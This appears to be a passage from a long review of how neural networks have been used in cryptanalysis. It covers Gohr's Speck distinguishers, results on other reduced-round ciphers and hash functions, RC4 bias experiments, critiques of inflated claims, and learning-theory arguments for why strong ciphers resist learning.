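For five to seven rounds, a network trained for a few minutes on one graphics card beat the table. At eight rounds ordinary training failed, so Gohr first trained the network on an easier version of the problem and then retrained it with 100 times as many samples. It then beat the table by 0.2 percentage points, about twice the stated measurement error. Its accuracy of 51.4 percent is still evidence of structure, but it takes about 1,300 pairs to put the result one standard deviation above chance, and the full cipher has another 14 rounds.

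### From distinguishing to key recovery

A distinguisher for a reduced cipher can help find the key of a slightly longer version. The attacker guesses the last round key and uses it to undo the last round. If the guess is correct, the result is output from one round fewer, which the distinguisher should score highly. Gohr tested both distinguishers this way against nine rounds, with 64 chosen pairs and 1,000 trials each. The network's lead over the table was two or three points per pair, but it ranked the correct round key first in 35.8 percent of trials, compared with 13 percent for the table.

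The main result was an attack on 11 rounds that took 15 minutes on average on a single thread of a desktop processor. Gohr estimated that the computation was equivalent to about 2³⁸ encryptions. Itai Dinur's 2014 attack, the previous best, used a similar amount of data but needed about 2⁴⁶ encryptions. Part of the improvement came from a better search, which used the scores for wrong keys to infer which bits of the guess were likely wrong and so skipped most of the possible keys.

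Dinur's method extended further, to 14 rounds, but it needed an estimated 2⁶³ encryptions, hardly better than trying every 64-bit key. The speed record for 11 rounds also returned to classical cryptanalysis in 2022, when Alex Biryukov and colleagues published an attack that recovers the key in seconds without a neural network but needs far more chosen messages.

### The choices a person made

Gohr writes that manual cryptanalysis defined the network's learning task, shaped the overall attack and extended the trained distinguishers to more rounds. The most important choice was the input difference, which Gohr took from a published differential attack because one round of Speck always turns it into a simple two-bit difference.

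Gohr's result depended heavily on his choice of input difference. In 2021, Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, trained the same kind of network with the input difference that a cryptanalyst would normally prefer for five rounds. The best five-round trail from that difference is 16 times as likely as the best one from Gohr's, but the network's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 75.9 percent. They found that Gohr's difference has the most likely trail over three or four rounds, and suggested choosing differences by their behaviour one or two rounds before the output.

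Researchers have since automated part of this choice. Gohr's code repository, *deep speck*, includes an early neural search for input differences. Gerault and colleagues describe a later procedure that uses the 2021 findings to choose differences automatically. With a network not specially adapted to Speck, the procedure matched Gohr's accuracy at eight rounds and also produced distinguishers for several other ciphers. A person still decided that the network should look for traces of a difference between two plaintexts.

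### What the network had learned

Gohr had already shown that the network used more than the output difference. The test masked both ciphertexts of a real pair by XORing them with the same random value, which changes the ciphertexts but not the difference between them. A distinguisher that used only the difference could not tell masked pairs from unmasked ones. Without retraining, Gohr's networks distinguished them with an accuracy of 70.7 percent after five rounds and 50.7 percent after eight.

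To identify the extra information, Benamira and colleagues first trained new networks on only the difference between the two ciphertexts. These networks were 90.6, 75.4 and 58.3 percent accurate for five, six and seven rounds, slightly less accurate than the classical table. The original networks' advantage therefore came from the values of the ciphertexts.

They then collected real five-round pairs that the network had scored above 0.9. They had kept the keys, so they could undo the last rounds and look at the differences inside the cipher. After three rounds, two before the output, 12 of the 32 difference bits nearly always had the same values. Real pairs show this pattern with probability 88 percent, and a random difference matches it about once in 4,096 cases. Pairs with the pattern made up 87 percent of all real pairs, and the network classified 99.3 percent of them as real. It classified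 90 percent of all real pairs correctly, so the pattern explains nearly all of its correct "real" answers.

The network could detect this without the key because a Speck ciphertext reveals part of the previous round. Each round ends by XORing the new left half into the rotated right half, and anyone can reverse that step to recover the earlier right half exactly. Recovering the earlier left half requires the unknown round key, but the visible values make some earlier differences more likely than others because they limit which carries can have occurred.

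To check the explanation, Benamira and colleagues built a distinguisher without machine learning. It undoes the last round with every possible value of the relevant key bits, looks up how common each resulting difference is, and averages the results. They gave it the same 10 million training pairs as Gohr's network. Its accuracy was 93.0 percent for five rounds, 78.8 for six and 60.3 for seven, compared with 92.9, 78.8 and 61.6 for the network. The two methods gave the same answer for 97.6 percent of five-round pairs.

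They concluded that Gohr's networks were "not really producing novel cryptanalysis attacks" and instead extracted more information from limited data. That is fair in that cryptographers already knew the ingredients. But the new test also improved on earlier classical distinguishers, and its inventors found it by studying a network that had already outperformed them. At seven rounds the network still led by 1.3 points, which the explanation did not account for. According to Gerault and colleagues, Bao and others later derived explicit rules for how the values in an addition affect its differences, and used them to strengthen the classical table.

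Detecting the pattern does not require a large network. Gerault and colleagues report that a version with one block of layers instead of ten is about as accurate at seven and eight rounds. Xiong, Wang and colleagues restricted the weights to −1, 0 and 1 in *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026), which cut the number of operations to 13.9 percent of the original and reduced accuracy on six rounds by 2.87 percent. The way the network processes its input matters more than its size. When Benamira and colleagues gave the raw ciphertexts to a standard method based on decision trees, it reached only about 76 percent accuracy on five rounds.

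### Results on other ciphers up to 2026

Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues report in *Survey* that 238 publications had cited Gohr's article by February 2025, 71 of them mainly about neural distinguishers. Progress on the original problem was still slow. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe their result as the first improvement to the Speck32/64 distinguisher since 2019. They improved its accuracy and extended it from eight rounds to nine by transforming the ciphertexts before training, an approach they chose after a theoretical analysis of how hard patterns in the ciphertexts are to learn.

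Practical key-recovery attacks later reached 13 rounds of Speck32/64, and a more demanding attack reached 14. Attackers can add rounds before a neural distinguisher with a classical differential trail, and after it by guessing round keys. The longest such attack on Simon32/64 covers 17 rounds, 11 of them with the network, and succeeds only 9 percent of the time.

Simon is a sister family to Speck that uses bitwise AND instead of addition. Simeck, which other designers published in 2015, is similar to Simon but uses different rotations and derives its round keys differently. Both have a version with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 32 rounds. With a single secret key, networks have reached 12 rounds of each, with accuracies of 51.4 percent on Simon and 51.6 percent on Simeck.

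Neural networks can attack more rounds when the attacker can see encryptions under two keys with a known relation. This is a much stronger assumption, since a well-designed system picks its keys independently. In a rotational-XOR attack, for example, the second plaintext is a rotated copy of the first with a few chosen bits flipped, and the two keys are related in a similar way. Rotating the inputs of an AND or an XOR rotates the output, so much of the relation survives each round, although the constants in the key schedule disturb it.

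*Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Distinguishers for AND-RX Block Ciphers* (Ebrahimi, Gerault and Palmieri, 2023) introduced neural distinguishers of this kind. They reached 11 rounds of Simon32/64 and 15 of Simeck32/64, with just under 55 percent accuracy on both. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended them to 14 and 17 rounds, respectively.

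Most of the gain on Simon seems to have come from a better starting relation. Liu and colleagues trained networks for every relation that flips one or two bits in the right half of the plaintext. For 11 rounds of Simon, the best one reached 92.2 percent accuracy. The left half of the ciphertext hardly affected the result, so they removed it to fit more pairs into each sample. At 17 rounds of Simeck, the final network was right 50.4 percent of the time. It classified 41.3 percent of real samples and 40.5 percent of random ones as real, an advantage of 0.008 even though each sample combined several pairs.

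Liu and colleagues also recovered keys. Their attack on 15 rounds of Simon32/64 succeeded 75 percent of the time and took about 2³² operations. Their attack on 17 rounds of Simeck32/64 succeeded 40 percent of the time and took 2⁵⁴ operations. They acknowledge that these attacks look weak compared with earlier neural attacks, which could add classical rounds in front. A single-key attack had already reached 17 rounds of Simeck.

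The table compares how many rounds networks and classical methods have reached. The classical figures are for single-key key-recovery attacks, some of which are barely faster than trying every key.

| Cipher | Rounds reached with networks | Rounds reached by classical attacks | Full cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speck32/64 | Distinguisher 9, key recovery 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Simon32/64 | Distinguisher 12 (14 with related keys), key recovery 17 | 24 | 32 |
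| Simeck32/64 | Distinguisher 12 (17 with related keys), key recovery 17 | 23 | 32 |
| PRESENT | Distinguisher 9 (10 with related keys) | 28 | 31 |
| KATAN32 | Distinguisher 71, key recovery 97 (125 with related keys) | 206 | 254 |
| DES | Key recovery 10 | 16 | 16 |

Classical attacks go further in every row. The comparison is clearest for DES, the US standard before AES. Cryptanalysts broke all 16 of its rounds in the early 1990s, while a network-based attack has reached 10. Networks have done best where data are scarce and the number of rounds is small, as in Gohr's attack on 11 rounds. The classical attacks that cover the most rounds often require a large share of all possible plaintexts, and they can exploit events far too rare to appear in a network's training data.

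### Why high accuracy can be misleading

For seven rounds of Speck32/64, Benamira and colleagues also combined a network's scores for multiple pairs, which were either all real or all random. The network is right 61.2 percent of the time on a single pair. They reported an accuracy of 80.8 percent with 10 pairs, 96.7 percent with 50, and 99.7 percent with 100.

A simple majority vote would have done almost as well. A network with 61.2 percent accuracy classifies about 61 of 100 pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of about five, so the majority is right about 99 percent of the time. The improvement comes from using 100 times as much data, as when a tester collects more RC4 keystreams, and not from any added weakness in the cipher.

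Combining pairs is legitimate, since an attacker usually has many of them, but it is unfair to directly compare a network that takes 64 pairs at once with Gohr's, which takes one. Gohr, Leander and Neumann (2022) reviewed many of the published networks in *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers*. Gerault and colleagues credit them with a formula that combines a single-pair network's scores for several pairs into one, which allows a fair comparison. They add that nobody has yet demonstrated a network that learns a feature present only across several pairs.

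One accuracy figure listed by Gerault and colleagues looks doubtful by the same arithmetic. For eight rounds of Speck32/64, they list one network at 93.9 percent and another at 56.4 percent, both using 64 ciphertexts (32 pairs) per sample. If each pair is classified correctly 51.4 percent of the time, a vote over 32 pairs would be correct about 56 percent of the time, which agrees with the lower figure. Reaching 93.9 percent by voting would take about 3,000 pairs. Combining scores can do better than voting because scores contain more information, but a third network in the list reached only 65.0 percent with twice as many ciphertexts. The 93.9 percent figure would make more sense for seven rounds, where voting alone gives about 91 percent.

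Some published claims fail for simpler reasons. Gerault and colleagues discuss a supposed distinguisher for seven rounds of a variant of the cipher GIFT. It was right 64.9 percent of the time on its training data but 50.0 percent on other data, so it had memorised its examples. Another network, meant to tell four input differences apart, scored 92 percent in training but 25 percent in testing, the same as guessing. A quantum neural network reached 53 percent on five rounds of Speck, but with only 1,000 samples, that is 1.9 standard deviations above chance.

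One group claimed distinguishers with more than 90 percent accuracy on all 28 rounds of GIFT-64 and 100 percent on the full PRIDE cipher. Gerault and colleagues reject both claims for lack of evidence. A distinguisher that accurate would be easy to confirm, since anyone could test it in minutes on fresh ciphertexts generated under new keys.

### Why small blocks flatter the method

Most of the best-known results concern ciphers with 32-bit blocks. These have only about 4.3 billion possible output differences, so a researcher can calculate the probability of each one and see how much a network adds to that analysis. Baksi, Breier and colleagues note in *Machine Learning Assisted Differential Distinguishers For Lightweight Ciphers* that using all output differences together usually works better than following a single trail, but that large blocks make this difficult. A 128-bit block has 2¹²⁸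 possible differences, too many to store in a table. A network might then be a useful approximation, but the classical test it is compared with would be weaker, so beating it would mean less.

Small blocks make key recovery easier too. Each round key of Speck32/64 has 16 bits, so an attacker can try all 65,536 values and score each one. In the versions of Speck with 128-bit blocks, a round key has 64 bits, and trying every value would take as much work as searching for the entire key of Speck32/64. The small block alone also lets an attacker distinguish Speck32/64 in counter mode from random data after about 2¹⁶ blocks, or 256 kilobytes, because its keystream blocks don't repeat as random blocks would.

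Larger versions of the same ciphers have more rounds, and networks have covered a slightly smaller share of them. Gerault and colleagues list results for one automated method, which used the same amount of training data each time. The network reached 8 of 22 rounds of Speck with 32-bit blocks, 8 of 27 with 64-bit blocks and 10 of 34 with 128-bit blocks. For Simon at the same block sizes, it reached 11 of 32, 13 of 44 and 20 of 72. The shares fall from around 35 percent to just under 30, so the method still works on large blocks. However, these results are for distinguishers with accuracies between 50.7 and 59.3 percent, not for key recovery.

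The design of the cipher matters at least as much as its block size. Benamira and colleagues tried their networks on two miniature versions of AES. With 16-bit blocks and three rounds, the network reached 61.0 percent accuracy, less than the 62.3 percent of a simple difference table built from the same number of pairs. The network appeared to use only the difference, and had not found the kind of extra information that networks found in Speck. With 32-bit blocks, the same size as in Speck32/64, the networks learned nothing significant. The 2024 survey compares neural distinguishers for more than 20 designs, but not for AES.

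## What has machine learning found in hash functions and stream ciphers?

Neural networks have detected structure in hash functions with few rounds and have rediscovered the largest bias in RC4, but classical methods had already achieved more in both cases. Some papers report success against full-strength ciphers, but those claims have failed replication, lack basic controls or depend on a mistake in how someone used the cipher.

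### Gimli, Ascon and other permutations

Several newer hash functions use the sponge construction of SHA-3 with a different permutation. Two such permutations are Gimli, which has a 384-bit state, and Ascon, which has a 320-bit state. Each is the core of both a hash function and a cipher, so structure in the permutation could matter for either.

Gohr's networks learned to separate real pairs of ciphertexts from random ones. Baksi and colleagues set a different task:

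1. Choose two or more input differences.
2. For many random inputs, apply one of these differences, run the reduced function on both inputs and record the difference between the outputs.
3. Train a network to name the input difference from the output difference.
4. Send inputs with the same differences to an unknown source and give its output differences to the network. If the source is random, the network can only guess.

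Random guessing between two input differences is right half the time, so clearly higher accuracy on fresh data reveals structure. The method worked on 8 of Gimli's 24 rounds, 3 of Ascon's 12, and 10 and 12 rounds of two versions of the Knot permutation. A variant that needs only one input difference worked on 4 rounds of Chaskey, an algorithm that authenticates messages on small devices.

For Gimli, Bellini and colleagues report that the network needs about 200,000 samples for training and 20,000 for the test. The classical distinguisher in their comparison needs 2⁵² samples (about 4.5 quadrillion), but that figure comes from following only the single most likely trail, whereas the network can use many output differences at once.

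Cryptanalysts obtained stronger results on Gimli without neural networks. Florez-Gutierrez, Leurent and colleagues (2020) computed an actual collision for the 8-round hash function and found a linear distinguisher for the full permutation. The distinguisher does not break the full hash function, because it needs access to the permutation's whole state and the hash function hides part of it. The collision is the better comparison because it covers as many rounds as the network does. It gives an attacker two messages with the same digest, while the network only distinguishes the outputs from random ones.

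Classical tests also reached more rounds than machine learning on Ascon, which NIST chose as its standard for small devices. Tests that combine a difference with a linear approximation had already distinguished five rounds in practice, two more than the neural network.

Bellini and colleagues also report that simple, fully connected networks did best on Gimli and that convolutional networks, which look for patterns among neighbouring inputs, were unsuitable. Gohr's successful network for Speck was convolutional, but Gohr had placed related ciphertext bits side by side. The disagreement may therefore come from how the researchers arranged the input bits.

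### Recovering a message from its digest

A preimage attack is more demanding than a distinguisher, because the network has to produce a message. Xoodyak, a finalist in the NIST competition that Ascon won, uses a 12-round permutation. Networks have accurately predicted messages from their digests when researchers cut the permutation to one round. This is an easy target, because each output bit then depends on only about twenty input bits through a quadratic formula. In 2023, cryptanalysts published a preimage attack on three rounds that computes forwards from the message and backwards from the digest and looks for a match in between. Unlike the networks' attack, it is far too slow to run.

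Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, replaced the bits of a hash function with "fuzzy" bits that can take values between 0 and 1, and replaced its logical operations with smooth formulas. For instance, a + b − 2ab equals the XOR of a and b when both are 0 or 1, and also gives a result for values in between. These changes were needed because training improves a network through many small corrections, which requires calculating how a slightly different answer would change the error. An ordinary hash function does not allow this calculation because its bits are either 0 or 1.

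The method recovered messages only partially, and only for a few rounds. More rounds are probably difficult because combining fuzzy bits with XOR makes the result less certain. If ten fuzzy bits each have the value 0.9, their XOR under the formula is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss.

### How cryptanalysts found collisions in MD5 and SHA-1

The most serious breaks of widely used hash functions came from people who studied how differences between inputs spread through the function. In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang, Dengguo Feng, Xuejia Lai and Hongbo Yu presented collisions in MD5, an older hash function by Rivest with a 128-bit digest. The birthday bound for MD5 is 2⁶⁴ computations, but their attack needed about 2³⁹.

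MD5 mixes each block of a message into its state in 64 steps. Wang and her colleagues chose two messages with small differences in three of the block's 16 words, and worked out how these differences could spread through the state and then mostly cancel. For this to happen, individual bits of the state must meet hundreds of conditions. An attacker can satisfy most of the early conditions directly, because each of the first 16 steps uses a new message word that the attacker can choose. The later conditions depend on chance, so the attacker has to try many messages. After the first block the two messages' states still differ slightly, and a second block removes that difference.

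SHA-1 took longer to break. In 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Yu described an attack that would need about 2⁶⁹ computations, well below the birthday bound. In February 2017, a team from the Dutch research institute CWI and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. The computation took about 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor time. Computer programs helped find the differential path, but they applied known rules for how each step changes a difference and did not learn from examples.

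A network trained on the inputs and outputs of MD5 would have had almost no chance of discovering the 2004 attack. A random pair of messages with the right difference practically never follows the differential path that the attack relies on, so the training data would contain no examples of it. MD5 digests of ordinary messages still look random, even though a laptop can now produce collisions in seconds. Passing every test for correlations between input and output therefore does not show that a hash function is secure.

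Cryptanalysts still rely on differential methods to attack newer designs. In *Practical Collision Attacks on Reduced-Round Xoodyak Hash Mode*, Li, He and Qiu (2025) count one such method among the most powerful collision attacks on sponge-based hash functions.

### Networks trained on RC4

RC4 is a useful test for machine learning because researchers already know which biases a network should find. In *Deep Learning based Cryptanalysis of Stream Ciphers*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict a keystream byte from the key. They generated 400,000 random 5-byte keys with their keystreams, used 80 percent for training and kept the rest for testing. They used a separate small network for each of the first ten keystream bytes, and each network took about 16 seconds to run.

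Only the network for the second byte clearly beat chance. It was right for 0.73 percent of the test keys, where guessing would be right for 0.39 percent. The other nine scored between 0.39 and 0.42 percent, and keys of up to 32 bytes gave similar results. The successful network probably learned to answer 0 every time, whatever the key. Because of the bias that Mantin and Shamir found, that answer is right about 0.78 percent of the time.

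Mishra and colleagues concluded that the other bytes behaved as if uniformly distributed. But the networks had too little data to detect the weak bias towards zero that Maitra, Paul and Sen Gupta had already proved for bytes 3 to 255 in *Attack on Broadcast RC4 Revisited* (2011).

The first network missed the bias that Roos reported in 1995, even though it received the key and had enough training data. About 1,250 of its 320,000 training keys had first and second bytes that add up to 0 modulo 256. For these keys, the first keystream byte should equal the third key byte plus 3 in about 170 cases, compared with five by chance, so a simple count would have revealed the bias. A network that used this relation would have been right 0.44 percent of the time, but this one stayed at 0.40 percent, even on its training data. To find the bias, it would have had to learn two additions modulo 256 and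 apply the second only when the first gives 0.

A more careful experiment used RC4 as the Wi-Fi protocol WEP did. In *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning*, Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026) trained networks to tell encryptions of two zero bytes from encryptions of two random bytes. Encrypting zeros reveals the keystream itself, so the networks had to distinguish the first two keystream bytes from random ones. The researchers trained on 10 million ciphertexts, tested on another 10 million, and repeated everything three times with new keys.

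Four types of network reached accuracies between 50.12 and 50.16 percent. The gain is tiny, but with 30 million test ciphertexts, even the lowest accuracy is about 13 standard deviations above chance. Calderon and colleagues attribute the gain to the second-byte bias. They also ran a chi-squared test on the byte counts in each ciphertext, and its accuracy was 50.00 percent. That baseline is too weak to show an advantage for the networks, because its result for a two-byte ciphertext depends only on whether the two bytes are equal, not on whether the second is zero.

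In another test, the networks received an RC4 ciphertext and a plaintext and had to classify them as matching or not. Because of the extra zeros in the keystream, a matching pair is more likely to have the same byte at the same position in both texts. The chi-squared test could detect the bias here, and did better than the networks.

| Task | Training data | Networks | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
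| Mishra and colleagues: predict the second keystream byte from the key | 320,000 keystreams | 0.73% | Always answer 0: about 0.78% |
| Calderon and colleagues: tell encrypted zeros from encrypted random bytes | 10 million ciphertexts | 50.12–50.16% | Check whether the second byte is 0: about 50.20% |
| Calderon and colleagues: match a ciphertext to a plaintext | 10 million pairs | 50.04–50.06% | Check whether a byte repeats: 50.19% |

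The first two figures for simple rules are calculated from the known size of the bias, and the third is the measured result of the chi-squared test. No network beat a one-line rule. In the experiments of Calderon and colleagues, this may be partly because the networks received each byte as a single number, which makes it awkward to pick out one exact value or check whether two bytes are equal.

Neither study reported a new bias. *Deep Learning based Analysis of Stream Ciphers A5/1 and RC4* (Prajapati, 2023) also used networks to detect biases, but cryptanalysts had broken both ciphers long before. These experiments are too small to show whether RC4 has undiscovered biases that a network could find. The 2013 count by AlFardan and colleagues covered nearly two million times as many keystreams as the largest of these training sets.

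### Trivium, Hitag2 and ChaCha20

Mishra and colleagues also applied their method to the stream ciphers RC4A, Trivium and TRIAD. None of the networks did noticeably better than chance. For RC4A, the result is consistent with the designers' claim that they removed the second-byte bias. It is not evidence for or against the repeated pairs that Mantin found in RC4A, because those take millions of bytes to detect.

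The Trivium and TRIAD experiments tested whether the networks could predict each of the first 256 keystream bits and the first 32 bytes, using about 131,000 keystreams per cipher. With that many samples, the measured accuracy for a single bit varies by about 0.14 percentage points by chance, so a much smaller bias would have gone unnoticed. Trivium runs 1,152 set-up steps before it produces output. Tests with fewer steps would have shown whether the networks could detect structure in any version of the cipher.

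These networks predicted the keystream from the key, which an attacker doesn't have. *NNBits* describes a test that needs only the output. The test trains a group of networks to predict some bits of each sequence from the rest, much like the next-bit test in Yao's theorem.

A network that fails may lack information that a real attacker would have. Calderon and colleagues showed this with RSA, a public-key cipher, used without random padding. Their networks had to decide whether a ciphertext matched a given plaintext. Anyone with the public key can check this by encrypting the plaintext and comparing the results, but the networks did not have that key, and their average accuracies stayed between 49.91 and 50.07 percent.

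A result on Hitag2, a stream cipher used in car keys, has the opposite problem. In *Neural Cryptanalysis*, Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019) trained a network to predict the cipher's next output bit from its 48-bit internal state. The network reached 66 percent accuracy with 65,536 examples and 98 percent with about a million. But an attacker does not see the internal state. The network had learned the last step of a public algorithm, which anyone who has the state can compute without machine learning.

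Xiao and colleagues concluded that Hitag2 is weaker than three-round DES, on which their network stayed at 50 percent. Hitag2 is weak, and others had broken it by different means. But the comparison is unfair, because the network saw all the secret information in the Hitag2 task and had to work without the key in the DES task.

The most striking recent claim is that a neural network can distinguish the output of ChaCha20, a 20-round stream cipher that protects a lot of web traffic, from random strings with 73 percent accuracy. *Neural Stringology Based Cryptanalysis of EChaCha20* (Kebande, 2026) reports this result and also examines a variant called EChaCha20. Kebande generated 50,000 keystreams of 65,536 bits each, all with fresh keys, and as many random strings. A program counted short patterns in each string, and the network used these counts to decide which strings came from the cipher.

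If that were correct, it would be one of the most important results in the field. A majority vote over 100 keystreams, less than a megabyte in total, would identify ChaCha20 almost every time. Kebande points out that the method does not recover keys and is not a practical attack, but a distinguisher this strong would still mean that ChaCha20 is not pseudorandom.

The paper's inconsistent figures are a reason to doubt its results. It gives the accuracy of telling full EChaCha20 from random strings as 86 percent in one place, 54 percent in another and 74 percent in a third. With 15,000 test strings, chance would typically shift an accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, too little to explain these differences. The 86 percent for all 20 rounds is also higher than the 78 percent for 12 rounds in another experiment, although more rounds should make the task harder.

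Kebande reports no control test in which both sets of strings were random. In such a test, the researcher labels one set of random strings "cipher" and another "random", then repeats the whole procedure. The network's accuracy should be close to 50 percent. If it is higher, the network has picked up a difference in how the researcher prepared the two sets, such as file format or processing order. Without this control and an independent repetition, the result is not credible evidence against either cipher.

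### Claims about full-strength ciphers

In 2012, Mohammed Alani claimed that a neural network could decrypt full DES without the key after training on about 2,000 plaintext–ciphertext pairs, and that the attack took 51 minutes on average. For triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, he reported about 4,000 pairs and 72 minutes. The best classical known-plaintext attack on DES needs trillions of pairs, so this would have been a major advance.

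Alani did not publish any source code, and Xiao and colleagues could not reproduce the result. They tested the same type of network on a single round of DES, which leaves half of the block unencrypted. A network can get 75 percent of the bits right by copying that half and guessing the rest. The network they tested reached only 75 percent, so it had learned nothing about the encrypted half. Bellini and colleagues also considered the original claim implausible, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had trained a network to imitate even a reduced-round version of AES.

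A network can also get a perfect score because the experiment uses one fixed key. If a stream cipher always starts with the same key and public starting value, it always produces the same keystream. Each ciphertext bit then either always equals the message bit or always differs from it. A network can learn which from a few examples, and its predictions will be correct for every new message, but they become useless once the key or the starting value changes.

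Repeated plaintext blocks cause a similar illusion. Electronic codebook (ECB) mode encrypts each block separately, so repeated plaintext blocks produce repeated ciphertext blocks. Bellini and colleagues describe several experiments in which classifiers identified ciphers or encrypted images in ECB mode. In two of them, the classifiers failed when the same ciphers ran in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode, which mixes each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block. Those classifiers had detected only the repetition in the messages.

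A 2018 study did report better-than-chance results in CBC mode with ciphers including DES, Blowfish, Serpent, Twofish and Rijndael (the original name of AES). Ciphertext length is one possible explanation. DES and Blowfish use 64-bit blocks and the others use 128-bit blocks, so padding the same message to full blocks can produce different lengths. A convincing experiment would need ciphertexts of equal length, with a new key and a new random starting value for each.

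Calderon and colleagues deliberately created a case in which networks seem to break AES. They reset the counter or starting value after every 1,000 encryptions, and their best networks then told encrypted zeros from encrypted random blocks with 99.9 percent accuracy. The zeros could produce only about 1,000 different ciphertexts, and each appeared hundreds of times in the training data and again in the test data, so the networks could memorise them. In most experiments, such an overlap is an error that inflates the score. Here it was the weakness they wanted to detect, and it came from the repeated counter rather than from AES.

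Comparing a result with the wrong guessing rate can also make a network look successful. In 2020, Jaewoo So reported that networks could recover keys for the full versions of Simon32/64 and Speck32/64 when the keys consisted of text characters, but not when they were random. Using only text characters left 2⁴⁸ possible keys instead of 2⁶⁴. The first bit of every ASCII character is 0, so a network can get at least 56 percent of these key bits right on average without using the ciphertext, compared with 50 percent for random keys.

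Claims to invert SHA-256 need the same check. SHA-256 pads a short message to a 512-bit block in a fixed way, so for 32-byte messages, half of the block is always the same. A network that learned only the padding and guessed the message would get 75 percent of the block's bits right on average, and researchers could mistake this for partial inversion. If the messages come from a small set, such as common passwords, a network can also memorise their digests. A valid test would score only the unknown bits, on random messages the network has never seen.

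Finally, a researcher who runs many experiments and reports the best one will sooner or later find an apparent flaw. Calderon and colleagues encrypted data with two ciphers in a row and tested 18 combinations, each with four networks and the chi-squared test. One network reached 50.18 percent accuracy on a combination of AES in two modes. Chance would produce a deviation that large in 0.45 percent of cases, so on its own the result might have passed for a weakness in AES. But in 90 tests, chance should produce about one result with a probability below 1 percent, and this was the only one. The researchers had set the threshold for each test at 0.01/90, or about 0.011 percent, and no combination met it.

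## Why is a full-strength cipher hard for a neural network to learn?

Neural networks have found structure only in weakened designs and in ciphers such as RC4 that cryptanalysts had already broken. Learning theory offers two explanations. The first assumes that the cipher is pseudorandom, so it can't rule out a hidden flaw. The second doesn't rely on that assumption, but it describes a limit of the usual training methods, which can fail even on a cipher that is easy to break in other ways.

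### Finding a key as a learning problem

Rivest, in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a survey from 1991, called cryptanalysis and machine learning "sister fields". A cryptanalyst usually knows the cipher but not the key. The key selects one function from a known family, and the cryptanalyst tries to work out which one from examples of its inputs and outputs. Most concepts in one field have a counterpart in the other:

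| Cryptanalysis | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Secret key | Unknown target function |
| Set of possible keys | Class of possible functions |
| Known messages and their ciphertexts | Random examples |
| Messages that the attacker chooses | Queries that the learner chooses |
| Amount of ciphertext that determines the key | Number of examples that determines the function |

The last row shows that data are rarely the obstacle. Claude Shannon divided the length of the key by the redundancy of the language to calculate how much ciphertext an attacker needs before only one key gives a sensible message. Rivest's figure for the redundancy of English is 2.3 bits per letter, so about 56 letters are enough to determine a 128-bit key, but finding that key is still computationally difficult.

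In machine learning a good approximation is usually enough, while an attacker typically wants the exact key. Rivest noted that cryptographic functions normally have no good approximations. In a strong cipher, decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit gives output that looks unrelated to the message, so an almost correct guess appears no better than a random one. This is a serious handicap for neural networks, which learn through many small improvements.

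Rivest did think machine learning might help attackers in some cases. In one mode of operation, the sender XORs each message bit with the output of a secret function of the last few ciphertext bits. An eavesdropper who learned to predict that output 99 percent of the time could read 99 percent of the message bits. Rivest therefore advised designers to avoid functions that learning algorithms can learn, such as simple formulas that use each input bit only once. He also suggested trying back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, on cryptanalytic problems. He described these ideas as speculative.

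### Why nobody can learn a pseudorandom function

Suppose a program could study a cipher's outputs under a secret key and then predict one output bit for new inputs with 51 percent accuracy. Like a next-bit predictor, it would be a distinguisher. A random function's values at new inputs are independent of everything the program has seen, so the program's accuracy on a random function would be close to 50 percent. Over 40,000 new inputs, 51 percent is four standard deviations above that. A pseudorandom function has no efficient distinguisher, so no efficient program can learn it, even approximately and even if the program chooses its own examples. Leslie Valiant drew this conclusion in 1984, in the paper that introduced the modern theory of efficient learning.

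The difficulty follows from work by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali in *How to Construct Random Functions*, where they described learning as an exam. The learner queries the function, then picks a new input and receives two values in random order. One is the function's output for that input and the other is random, and the learner has to say which is which. They proved that a family of efficiently computable functions passes every feasible statistical test exactly when no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing on this exam.

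Converting a test into a learner can lose a lot of accuracy, as in Yao's theorem about predicting the next bit. A test with a 1 percent advantage that makes 1,000 queries guarantees only a learner that beats guessing by one part in 200,000. A statistical flaw in a cipher therefore may not give an attacker useful predictions.

Goldreich and colleagues compared this problem to discovering the laws of physics through experiments. If one-way functions exist, some functions are easy to compute but impossible to infer efficiently from any feasible set of experiments. Scientists therefore could not always approximate a simple law of nature, even if they could choose their experiments.

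Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended the argument to much simpler functions by treating an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt messages and so collect unlimited examples of ciphertexts with their correct decryptions. If a learner could infer the decryption function from these examples, the encryption would be insecure. They showed that an efficient learner for small logical formulas, or for a simple kind of neural network with a fixed number of layers, could break RSA encryption, even if the learner was only slightly better than guessing.

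A small network can therefore compute a function that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. This does not mean that networks in general are hard to train. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, such results show that networks can encode hard prediction problems when the data is unrestricted. Ordinary data may be much easier to learn from.

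### The assumption behind the argument

The argument is circular as evidence about a particular cipher. If AES has a flaw that a network could find, AES is not pseudorandom and the theorem does not apply to it. In 1994, someone could have used the same reasoning to conclude that no network would ever predict a byte of RC4 better than chance, and they would have been wrong about the second byte, which is biased.

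Removing the assumption would take a breakthrough, because an unconditional proof that efficient programs cannot learn ciphers would also prove P ≠ NP. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit that fits a cipher's examples, and that with a modest number of examples, the circuit would also be accurate on new inputs.

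### Parities and estimated averages

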